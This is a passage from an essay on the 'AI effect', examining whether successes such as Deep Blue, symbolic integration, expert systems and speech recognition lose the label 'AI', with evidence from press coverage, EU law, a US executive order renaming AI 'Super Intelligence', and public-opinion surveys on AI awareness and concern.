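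Hofstadter changed his criterion, but it is hard to call the change evasive. He had claimed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. When Deep Blue, which could only play chess, was about to reach that level, he had to either credit it with general intelligence or give up the claim. He could not plausibly do the first because, as Davis points out, Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He gave up the claim in a newspaper, a correction one would expect from Bailey's account of chess. He also had an older reason to be unimpressed, since he wanted AI to explain how people think. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess and asks whether that tells us anything about how we play it.

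John McCarthy was disappointed for a different reason. The machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, took as a measure of how little anyone understood the principles of AI. He thought programmers had substituted "computer power for thought". Human players discard most moves without examining them, and they often analyse the two sides of the board separately before considering how they interact. Chess programs no longer used the first method and had never used the second. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race.

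McCarthy held this standard before the defeat. In a 1989 draft, he wrote that chess programming rarely pursued scientific aims, and made the same objection about the amount of computation (McCarthy 1989). By his account, Deep Blue's predecessor first beat a grandmaster that year. He wanted computer chess to be better AI, and suggested tournaments with severe limits on computing, but he did not say that it wasn't AI. Books now credit him with the line that nobody calls a thing AI once it works, but his complaint about Deep Blue, the most famous example, was about *how* it worked. That complaint was slightly too strong, since a later version of the review includes a note that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in the tree.

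In 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. After the rematch, he admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow that it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it showed no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of parts that are not themselves intelligent, so the workings of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind. Grandmasters, he added, seem insightful partly because they are unaware of what their brains are doing. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap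 its wings, and settled on calling it "a little bit" intelligent.

Hofstadter and McDermott hardly disagreed about what Deep Blue could do, but they used the same analogy for opposite purposes. Hofstadter compared thinking to flapping, which the machine doesn't need, while McDermott compared it to flying, which the machine achieves.

Of these commentators, only Hofstadter clearly changed his criterion. Simon had been wrong about the date and, he said, about the method, but he did not raise the standard, and said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." The philosopher John Searle, who had long argued against the possibility of mechanical thought, compared the machine to a pocket calculator. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. In 1998 Selmer Bringsjord argued, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for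 Deep Blue*, that chess reduces in theory to mathematical operations and that the true test is creativity, such as writing fiction. The critics seem to have dropped chess as soon as Deep Blue won only when their separate views are treated as one.

Kasparov and his adviser, if anything, saw too much intelligence in Deep Blue. In 1996 both said they had begun to sense artificial intelligence in it. In the first game of the rematch, the machine made a baffling sacrifice that looked to Kasparov like human interference or a flash of ingenuity. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* recounts that Murray Campbell, one of the builders, revealed much later that the move was a fault. The program had failed to settle on a best move and played one at random. The episode fits Turing's remark that we imagine intelligence in behavior we cannot explain or predict.

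On its website, IBM asked whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence and answered "no". Korf reported this before the rematch, when Deep Blue had not yet won a major match, so success cannot have been IBM's reason for refusing the label. Many people in the field kept it. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) counted work on computer games among the most successful and visible results of AI research, and Distillations still classes Deep Blue as narrow AI. Chess lost its standing as proof of thought much more completely than it lost the name "AI".

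### What Hofstadter feared later

Fear of AI persisted after people stopped counting chess as a sign of intelligence. A Washington Examiner commentary on the rematch called the machine a "brute" and treated its second game as a glimpse of "the terrors to come". Hofstadter is a more useful example because he made statements decades apart.

In 1996 Hofstadter contrasted chess with music and literature, which he thought needed a soul. He said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Kim asked him what he now found frightening. He said he had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then computers had started doing things they shouldn't be able to do, and he listed the defeat of Kasparov, Go, translation, answers to difficult questions and "even writing poetry".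 He said humanity might soon be eclipsed, which he found terrifying.

Deep Blue is on that list although Hofstadter had decided 27 years earlier that chess took no thought. That judgement gave him no lasting comfort. It may have made things worse, because every task that machines can do without thought leaves fewer tasks that separate us from them. When machines began to write poetry, he did not pick another task to replace it as a sign of thought. He said that he had to start assigning meaning to the symbols these systems use, and that where there is meaning there are ideas and some thinking.

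In the same summer, Hofstadter also warned against treating the machines as reliable authorities about the world, as The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports. His alarm has lasted for years. The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* says he had expressed similar worries in private since at least 2014, and he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he was still "very frightened". The case of one unusual man cannot show how most people would react, but it refutes the idea that fear has to fade once people stop being impressed by a particular success.

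### Symbolic algebra

Symbolic algebra programs manipulate formulas instead of numbers, for example to find the exact integral of an expression. Fateman (1992) recalls in *Frontiers for Computer Algebra in AI* that people began building them in the 1960s partly because they thought mathematical reasoning was a good place to demonstrate artificial intelligence. In the lecture *Symbolic Integration*, Fateman sets out the thinking of the time and invites students to find the flaws. The argument was that MIT freshmen are especially intelligent and study calculus, so calculus problems must require intelligence, and a computer that solves them must be intelligent.

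*A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* reports that James Slagle's program SAINT solved 52 of the 54 MIT problems it attempted, in an average of two minutes each. It worked much as a student does, by trying things. One of its problems was the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2). Substituting x = sin y turns this into the integral of tan⁴ y, and substituting z = tan y turns that into the integral of z⁴/(1 + z²). Division gives z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²), whose terms all have standard integrals. Other substitutions lead to different expressions, some of them harder to integrate, so SAINT had to search for ones that worked.

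Later programs searched less. MIT's *The Spirit Of The Undertaking*, a set of lecture slides, traces the change. Joel Moses's program SIN recognised the form of a problem and almost always chose the right method first time. Robert Risch then found a procedure that is guaranteed to succeed if the expression has an integral of the required kind. (Fateman adds that the guarantee is weaker in practice, because the procedure relies on rules of thumb to decide whether some expressions equal zero, and most programs include only part of it.)

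After about 1970, work on symbolic algebra almost vanished from AI conferences and journals. Calmet and Campbell, in *A Perspective on Symbolic Mathematical Computing and Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this mainly to algorithms replacing heuristics, or rules of thumb, and link it to a saying among AI researchers that "AI exports its successes". The people who built the systems led the move away from AI. According to Fateman, they turned in the 1970s and 1980s to algorithms, programming languages and user interfaces. Moses had said from the start that he wanted a powerful integration program and was not studying problem-solving for its own sake. Symbolic algebra seems to have moved to another field, and there is little sign that anyone first insisted integration needed a mind and then retracted the claim because a machine could do it.

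The case also complicates the idea that a machine loses the label once people understand it. SAINT counted as AI although any calculus student could follow its steps. Risch's method ended up outside AI because specialists could prove it correct, even though, according to the MIT slides, users cannot follow it.

Calmet and Campbell saw the two fields converging again after nearly twenty years, because each had methods the other could use. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In an IBM article, Olivia Buzek, a developer advocate at the company, played down the result in terms people once used for Deep Blue: "It's just that the model tried more things." The article still presented the result as an achievement of AI, which shows that people can explain a result as brute force and still call it AI.

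### Expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules and applies them to new cases. An early example, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of what its fragments weigh. According to one of its rules, given in the MIT slides, a molecule is a ketone if two high peaks add up to the molecule's weight plus 28. The 28 is the weight of a carbon–oxygen group that both fragments contain. In a compound of weight 142, peaks at 57 and 113 satisfy the rule. Without such rules, the program would have to search an enormous number of structures, since even a formula with twenty carbon atoms can have over 14 million.

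Expert systems were accepted as AI, and in 1997 Korf described them as by far the field's most important and widespread practical application. Yet he said the people who built them had come to regard their work as a separate field. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems had slumped and funding for AI research had fallen, in one of the downturns known as AI winters. Korf thought the term "AI" had become tainted, partly because the field had failed to keep its early promises and partly because the name sounds boastful. Specialisation also contributed to the separation, as each branch of AI acquired its own conferences and journals. Korf complained, much as Russell did, that when the successful branches leave, AI keeps its failures and its unproven newcomers.

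IBM's website gave expert systems some of the credit for Deep Blue because the machine had a library of opening moves. Korf objected that the library was a table of moves with no rules in it, and suspected that the public found the term "expert systems" more palatable than "artificial intelligence". A 1997 mailing-list post, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, quotes a similar description of the machine as a "turbocharged 'expert system'" that reacts rather than thinks.

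Familiarity explains little of this, because most people had never knowingly used an expert system. The builders renamed their work, but nothing in Korf's account suggests that they changed their view of what intelligence is. If people drop a label because it is embarrassing, they should pick it up again once it becomes an asset, as companies did with "AI" after 2012, but they would have no reason to do so if they had dropped it because they got used to the machine.

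### Speech and printed characters

McDermott wrote in 1997 that most voice-recognition systems used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats the words a speaker meant as a hidden sequence and the recording as evidence about it. The program calculates which sequence would most probably have produced the recording. McDermott imagined somebody objecting that people cannot recognise words this way, because the words simply sound familiar. He hoped the objection sounded silly, since we have no idea from introspection how we recognise words.

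McDermott considered this work plainly part of AI. In the same year, Korf listed speech understanding and computer vision among the areas whose researchers often no longer thought of themselves as AI researchers. Both may well be right, since McDermott was describing techniques and Korf was describing researchers' affiliations. Calmet and Campbell add that some methods for finding edges and shapes in images stopped appearing at AI conferences once algorithms replaced the rules of thumb, as had happened with symbolic algebra.

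Both abilities then became product features. Phones take dictation and scanners turn pages into text, and the buttons are usually named for the task. This is the closest of the standard cases to the Stanford panel's sequence, in which people get used to a technology and stop considering it AI, but it is also the worst documented. To show that familiarity was the cause, we would need to know what the same users called these features at first and later, because button names only reflect what manufacturers thought would be clear.

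The philosopher Tim van Gelder wrote in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997) that people lose to arcade games, bridge programs and pocket chess machines so often that "we no longer notice it". He was pointing out how odd it was that Deep Blue's match had seized the world's attention. Years of losing to cheap chess computers had not made people indifferent to a much better one.

### Go, translation and the missing denominator

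Some successes have kept the label. Saffo proposed Go as the next measure in 1996, and McCarthy explained in 1997 that Go programs were weak because the game made it "absolutely necessary" to divide the board into parts, which nobody knew how to make computers do well. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by combining neural networks with tree search. Its designers did not program it to divide up the board, although the networks may have learned to do something similar. McCarthy may therefore have made Hofstadter's mistake of assuming that a machine would need the human method, but people continued to call Go programs AI after AlphaGo's win.

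Machine translation, one of the field's early goals during the Cold War, is a harder case for the claim that the label "AI" always recedes. People now use it casually on menus and web pages, yet GovAI's survey still listed it among the applications of AI. If familiarity were enough to remove the label, translation should have lost it. The explanation that programs lose the label once people understand them fits this case better, because modern translation programs are neural networks whose workings even specialists cannot fully explain. The commercial appeal of the word "AI" may also help translation keep the label.

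| Case | Who withdrew the label or the credit | Who kept it | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hofstadter withdrew "thought"; IBM avoided "AI" | Games researchers, popular histories | A narrow method was enough; for IBM, AI's reputation |
| Symbolic algebra | Most researchers, for about twenty years | Some courses on AI | Algorithms replaced heuristics |
| Expert systems | Many of the builders | Korf and others in AI | Reputation and specialisation |
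| Speech and characters | Many researchers, makers of products | McDermott | Specialisation, perhaps familiarity |
| Go | Few people | Most people | |
| Translation | Few people | GovAI's survey | |

In all four standard cases, some people stopped describing the technology as AI or as intelligent, but the label came close to disappearing only in symbolic algebra, and that was among researchers. Most of the evidence concerns specialists and companies rather than the general public, whose reactions matter most to the claim that feared AI will never *seem* to arrive.

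The label receded in all four cases, but writers chose these examples because they fit the pattern, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating how often the label recedes. They do show that the AI effect happens, and that it can result from a discovery about the task, a move to another discipline or a bad reputation. Estimating a rate would require a list of AI problems made before anybody knew which ones would keep the label, including those that machines later solved without any dispute over the term.

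Korf's article lists eight areas that began as parts of AI and had their own conferences and journals by 1997, including machine learning and natural language processing. Those two are now central to what most people mean by AI, so an area that separates from AI can later return. Korf chose the eight because they had separated, so the list cannot show how often that happens.

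## How the word is used in print, marketing and law

According to the label claim, "AI" always moves on to what machines cannot yet do. The 2010s are enough to refute this, because the word spread during that decade to things machines already did. Researchers had dropped the word several times before, but often for reasons that had little to do with whether their programs worked.

### Dropping the label and picking it up again

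Bender thinks "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since its first use. In 1955 McCarthy and his co-applicants needed a name that would tie their varied plans together, appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, looked for a nefarious origin for the term and found only ordinary academic marketing. McCarthy had just co-edited a book soberly titled *Automata Studies*, which attracted mostly narrow mathematical papers. He wanted a name that would bring in work on language and games. Many people at the Dartmouth workshop disliked the name he chose.

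The label "AI" can help researchers raise money, but it becomes a burden when funders lose faith in the field. The US cut funding after a critical report in 1966, and Britain did so after another in 1973. Both reports contrasted the field's enthusiasm with its results. During these AI winters, Bender writes, researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech and planning, often without calling them AI. Many builders of expert systems did the same after the slump of the late 1980s. Researchers can drop the label in a winter whether or not their projects work, because they need the next grant either way. The AI effect, by contrast, is supposed to remove the label from things that work.

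In the 2010s the label "AI" came back and covered more than before. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how it spread. Scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries, and few of them called it AI. Much of machine learning is large-scale curve-fitting, and courses often start with fitting a straight line. Once people treated machine learning as a branch of AI, they could also call old methods of data analysis AI, often to benefit from the hype. Hawley reports that some researchers chose their terms by how much excitement they caused, with "statistics" causing the least, "machine learning" more and "AI" the most.

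Much of the pressure to use the term "AI" came from outside the field. Artzi credits the historian Stephanie Dick with observing that machine-learning researchers did not adopt it willingly, and that it reached them through funding programmes and publicity. Appleton similarly writes in *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI* that people in the field rarely use the term and prefer to name the technique. If so, a program that researchers call "logistic regression" could be marketed as "AI".

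Hawley acknowledges that the label also recedes. People increasingly say "facial recognition" rather than "AI", and many phone users may no longer think of dictation as AI. Hawley offers no measurements for this, but it is sensible to conclude that the range of things that count as AI both grows and shrinks. The claim that the label "always" recedes accounts only for the shrinking.

Hawley also describes a personal test of Turing's idea that understanding a machine removes the temptation to see intelligence in it. As an astrophysicist, Hawley had written many programs that approach the solution of an equation step by step, but had never thought of them as learning. Then a small neural network from a tutorial, which learned to add binary numbers, seemed to Hawley like a tiny agent. Hawley lost some enthusiasm after rebuilding its calculations in a spreadsheet, but mostly because the work was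 tedious. Two years later, showing the code to students was nearly as exciting as the first time. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that knowing how a program works does not always remove the impression of intelligence.

IBM avoided the word "AI" for Deep Blue in the 1990s, but by the end of the 2010s the word was valuable enough for a company to claim it falsely. In a March 2024 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the investment adviser Delphia had told clients and the public between 2019 and 2023 that it used AI and machine learning to incorporate client data into its investment process, when it did not have the capabilities it claimed. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $225,000 civil penalty. The SEC did not have to decide what counts as AI, because the advertised system did not exist.

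### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured how the *New York Times* wrote about AI between 1986 and 2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Each paragraph went to three paid online workers, who rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes or fears from a fixed list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then dropped the irrelevant paragraphs and calculated what share of each year's articles discussed AI.

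The share fell with the AI winter that began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. These totals show only how popular the word was. The newspaper's own subject keywords are a better guide to what it referred to. The keywords most closely associated with AI included speech in the late 1980s, translation and handwriting in the early 1990s, chess in the late 1990s, vacuum cleaners in the early 2000s, search engines in the late 2000s and driverless vehicles after 2010.

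This looks like the moving frontier that the Stanford panel described, but the keywords are only a sample, and a subject missing from a later period's list may still have been called AI. Fast and Horvitz mention that computer games stayed strongly associated with AI after they first appeared. Voice recognition is on the list for 2005 to 2009, about twenty years after speech was listed. A proper test would count how often articles about each technology used the word "AI" each year.

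The quotations in the study are harder to reconcile with the label claim, because several of them apply "AI" to things machines could already do. In 2006 the newspaper wrote that a search engine called Accoona used "a heavy dose of artificial intelligence" to find results that Google might miss. In 2016 it reported that US regulators might treat the AI system piloting a Google car as the driver. The Accoona example gives some support to Appleton, who thinks that "AI" stands for whatever is new and barely understood, and that Google's search engine lost the label as it became banal. Accoona was the newcomer and had the label, though this may only reflect good publicity.

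Fast and Horvitz also found that the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Fear of AI's effect on jobs also rose. The complaint that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and one worker's vote was enough to count a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. But they found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, using a program trained on the newspaper data, so the increase is probably real. If wider use of the word had made writers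 comfortable with AI, this fear should have taken up a smaller share of the coverage.

### The chess program in European law

A shift in what "AI" means causes little trouble in a newspaper, but a law has to define which machines it covers. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and mostly regulates "AI systems". According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a tool that is not an AI system is not covered by much of the Act, including prohibitions that carry fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

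The European Commission approved draft guidance on the definition in February 2025 and issued the final text in July, as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The definition has seven elements, and the most important is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Commission accepts that two families of techniques can do this: machine learning, and techniques that work from knowledge people have encoded, including expert systems and "search and optimisation methods". It also describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though they can infer in a narrow way.

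| Group outside the definition | Examples the Commission gives |
|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Learned models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | Ordinary spreadsheets, database searches, sales charts |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax search |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |

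Deep Blue's basic method was minimax, which works backwards through a tree of moves. The Commission does not mention Deep Blue, the most famous machine in the history of the AI effect, but there would be a good case for exempting it.

The Commission reasons that such a program can assess a position without having learned from data, and may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn. This fits poorly with the rest of the guidelines. Expert systems do not learn from data either, but the Commission calls early ones for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of AI. Elsewhere it calls certain medical expert systems "non-AI". The guidelines also count search methods as AI but exclude a chess program that uses them. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

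One sentence in the Commission's official guidance comes close to adopting the AI effect, because it treats familiarity as evidence that something is not AI. The Commission suggests that one indication that an optimisation system does no more than "basic data processing" could be that people have used it in an established way "for many years".

This could weaken regulation. A city might use a learned model to decide where its ambulances should wait. In the first year everybody calls it AI, and the city has to follow whatever rules apply. Fifteen years later every city has one, and the manufacturer argues that such a well-established method is only data processing. If that argument succeeded, the rules would no longer apply, even though the program may still leave the same districts waiting too long. As the guidelines stand, the danger is limited. Long use is only a possible indication, the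 passage concerns aids to optimisation, and the Commission still counts the spam filter, which has long been in use, as AI. The Commission adds that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

Legislators can avoid the problem by regulating something they can measure. The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. This threshold doesn't change as people get used to the model. But it can still go out of date, because better methods may produce an equally capable model with less computing. Somebody therefore has to review it.

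A rule can also refer directly to capability. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the most advanced, or "frontier", models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, government agencies will develop a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency will use to decide which models qualify. A model's score does not depend on what anyone calls it. But "frontier" is a relative word, and if officials raised the qualifying score as models improved, a model that qualified one year could fail to qualify the next without having become safer. Outsiders could not easily tell, because the benchmark is secret. A capability criterion avoids this problem only if it stays the same or people can see when it changes.

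### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The US government recently moved a label in the opposite direction. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Where the rule applies, agencies must not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, according to the text quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

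The order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), gives two reasons for the change: today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence", and the new name better captures their promise. The White House thus responded to machines' success with a more flattering name, the opposite of the AI effect, in which people withhold a flattering word. Trump had also complained at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

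The new name covers the same machines. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. The existing definition refers to neither novelty nor human intelligence, so a system still meets it after becoming familiar. It is also so broad that the executive branch's official term "Super Intelligence" covers spam filters, because they predict which messages are junk.

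Superintelligence was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. In many warnings about losing control, it has that older meaning of a possible future machine. The order applied the term to software that agencies already had. The name changed on a Tuesday in September, but no machine gained a capability that day, so the new label is not evidence that superintelligence in the older sense has arrived.

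The change could still cause practical confusion. In the week Giella was writing, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He presumably meant the future machine, but under the order's definition a ban would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for advanced language models that have reached or are close to "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies mostly adopted the new term, but not consistently. The State Department described an economic security programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down the same page.

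### Two objections to a single scale

The Stanford panel put calculators, thermostats and brains on one spectrum, so it is natural to imagine the label "AI" moving along it as machines improve. Bender declines to define AI and the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest defines it very broadly, but neither view allows for such a scale.

Bender argues that "AI" does not refer to any single thing. People apply the term to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose moves in Go, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Selling all of these under one name, Bender argues, creates the illusion of a single technology that can learn anything, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. Attempts at a general definition also tend to fail. It is unclear, for example, whether AI means a machine that can do something only people could do before,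 or one that can do anything people can. On this view, funders, researchers and companies decided at different times what to call AI, and the label never moved along a scale. This account fits the record of the AI winters and the 2010s well.

The claim that all the systems are purpose-built is harder to defend now that a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems. A word can also be useful even if the things it describes share no common essence. Sinha (2026) shares much of Bender's suspicion of the vocabulary but, in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, compares AI to Ludwig Wittgenstein's family resemblances, in which overlapping similarities connect the members of a group although no one feature belongs to them all. People manage to talk about games, which are related in this way. Neither objection undermines Bender's practical advice that anyone who discusses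 AI should state which systems they mean.

In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) counts far more things as AI than most people would. Guest defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour, to some degree. An abacus qualifies because it takes over part of mental arithmetic. So does an alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake workers by tapping on their windows.

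Guest sorts these relationships by whether the technology displaces human labour, enhances it or replaces it, and considers displacement harmful, enhancement beneficial and replacement neutral. The kind of relationship does not depend on how advanced the device is. A simple machine could displace people's thinking while a sophisticated one enhanced it, and the same calculator might displace the thinking of a child learning arithmetic but enhance an engineer's. Ranking the machines from thermostat to brain would therefore not answer Guest's question, although it might matter a good deal to someone worried about losing control of them.

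On Guest's definition, a device remains AI however successful it becomes. The abacus still does work that people can do in their heads, so AI has been here since antiquity and the claim that the label always recedes is false. The fear of mass job loss is easy to express in Guest's terms, as large-scale displacement. But because the definition includes the abacus, "AI is here" would be true whether or not a dangerous machine existed, just as "AI is not here yet" stayed true in the ten-task example after the feared machine had arrived.

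## Surveys and experiments on familiarity, credit and fear

The milder form of the never-arrives argument is a prediction about how machines will seem to ordinary people. Press coverage, advertising and law are at best indirect evidence for it. Pollsters and psychologists have asked people directly, though usually to study something else.

### What people count as AI

In late 2024 Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used a product with AI in it during the past seven days. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese) reports that 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup also asked about six kinds of product: virtual assistants such as Siri, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shops. 99% reported using at least one in the past week, and 83% at least four. Half of those who had said no to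 the general question had used five or six. Gallup (2025) announced in January that almost two-thirds of Americans were unaware that they used AI.

That figure combines respondents who were unsure with those who said no, and it depends on all six products counting as AI. Gallup defined AI as computer systems able to do tasks that "normally require human intelligence". A weather app is a doubtful example, because most forecasts in 2024 still came from physical simulations of the atmosphere, which few people would call AI. A respondent who had used only the weather app could reasonably have answered no.

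Virtual assistants are a better test, because they talk and their makers advertise them as AI. Among people who said they had used no AI product that week, 35% had used a virtual assistant such as Siri or Alexa.

In December 2022, Pew Research Center gave 11,004 American adults a six-question quiz, reproduced in *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*. The email question asked which of four functions uses AI: marking a message as read after the user opens it, scheduling a message for later, categorising a message as spam, or sorting messages by time and date. Respondents could also choose "not sure". Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that only 30% of people got all six questions right. The email question was the hardest, with 51% correct, and the question on fitness trackers was the easiest, with 68%. Those on customer-service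 chatbots, shopping recommendations, face-recognising cameras and playlist recommendations came in between.

This quiz is easier than Gallup's general question because it implies that one of the four functions is AI. Someone who would never call a spam filter AI can still see that it is a better candidate than sorting by date. The quiz therefore measures whether people can tell what experts would call AI more than it measures how they use the word themselves.

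GovAI's survey, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, comes closest to measuring ordinary usage of the term "AI". They surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly assigned each a term: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Without defining the term, they asked which of ten technologies, "if any", used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Among people given the term "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Fewer than half ticked each of the other five: Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, Netflix's recommendations and Amazon's recommendations.

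The result for Google Translate weakens machine translation as a counterexample to the claim that the label "AI" always recedes. Specialists, including GovAI's own researchers, still call translation AI, but people who use it for everyday tasks such as reading menus perhaps never did.

### "No longer AI" or "never knew it was"

Zhang and Dafoe offered three explanations for the low figures. Respondents may have been inattentive, they may not have known that the products used AI, or the AI effect may have influenced their answers.

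Inattention explains part of it. Among people who were asked about robotics, only 68% ticked industrial robots, and the other third is unlikely to have thought it over and decided that industrial robots do not involve robotics. Zhang and Dafoe also found that people who spent too little or too much time on the survey were more likely to leave boxes unticked.

The other two explanations are harder to separate. People called driverless cars AI, though few had ever used one, and withheld the label from Google Search, as the AI effect predicts. But most people also called smart speakers and virtual assistants AI, and those were also common by then. The five technologies that most people called AI all talk, move about or have a body, while the others work out of sight on a web page. People may simply apply "AI" to machines that resemble the ones in films.

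Pew's results suggest that people fail to recognise AI because they don't know about it, rather than because they are used to it. Of the people who were online "almost constantly", 38% got all six questions right, compared with 6% of those who went online about once a day or less. Education explains some of this gap, as 53% of people with a postgraduate degree got full marks and only 14% of those with no more than a high-school diploma did. But if familiarity alone made people drop the label, those who spend the most time online should have been the least likely to recognise AI there.

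Showing that someone has stopped calling a technology AI requires asking them both before and after they got used to it, and none of these surveys did that. A quicker test would be to tell people how their spam filter works and ask again whether it is AI. Someone who never knew that it learns from examples might change their answer, while someone who knew and had stopped being impressed would not.

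What people say about their own use also fits poorly with the claim that the label "AI" always recedes. In December 2022, 27% of Americans told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a day. By February 2026 this had risen to 36%, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*. They also asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common answer, from about three in ten, was chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot, a product that about half the country already uses. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

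In 2026 a large share of Americans use the word "AI" for something they can open on their phones. The three surveys don't establish that the popular image of AI has moved from the future to the present, because they asked different questions. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found "futuristic" to be one of four main themes in how people felt about AI. In YouGov's *AI Technologies*, a poll of 1,000 American citizens in August 2023, the most popular choice from a list of ten was robotic automation, at 20%, ahead of text-generation tools at 13%. The format of the question also matters a good deal. When YouGov let people answer in their own words, chatbots were already among the most common responses.

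### Concern and use since 2021

If fear fades with familiarity, concern about AI should have fallen as people started using it. In six surveys, Pew Research Center has asked almost the same question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), covered 3,488 adults in June 2026, before the public alarm of that autumn. The last column below comes from other Pew surveys.

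| Year | More concerned | More excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and then stayed level while the share of people who had used ChatGPT more than doubled. The wording of the questions varied slightly, but not in ways that could plausibly hide a large fall in concern. The 2021 survey described AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, and the 2026 question on ChatGPT also asked about other chatbots.

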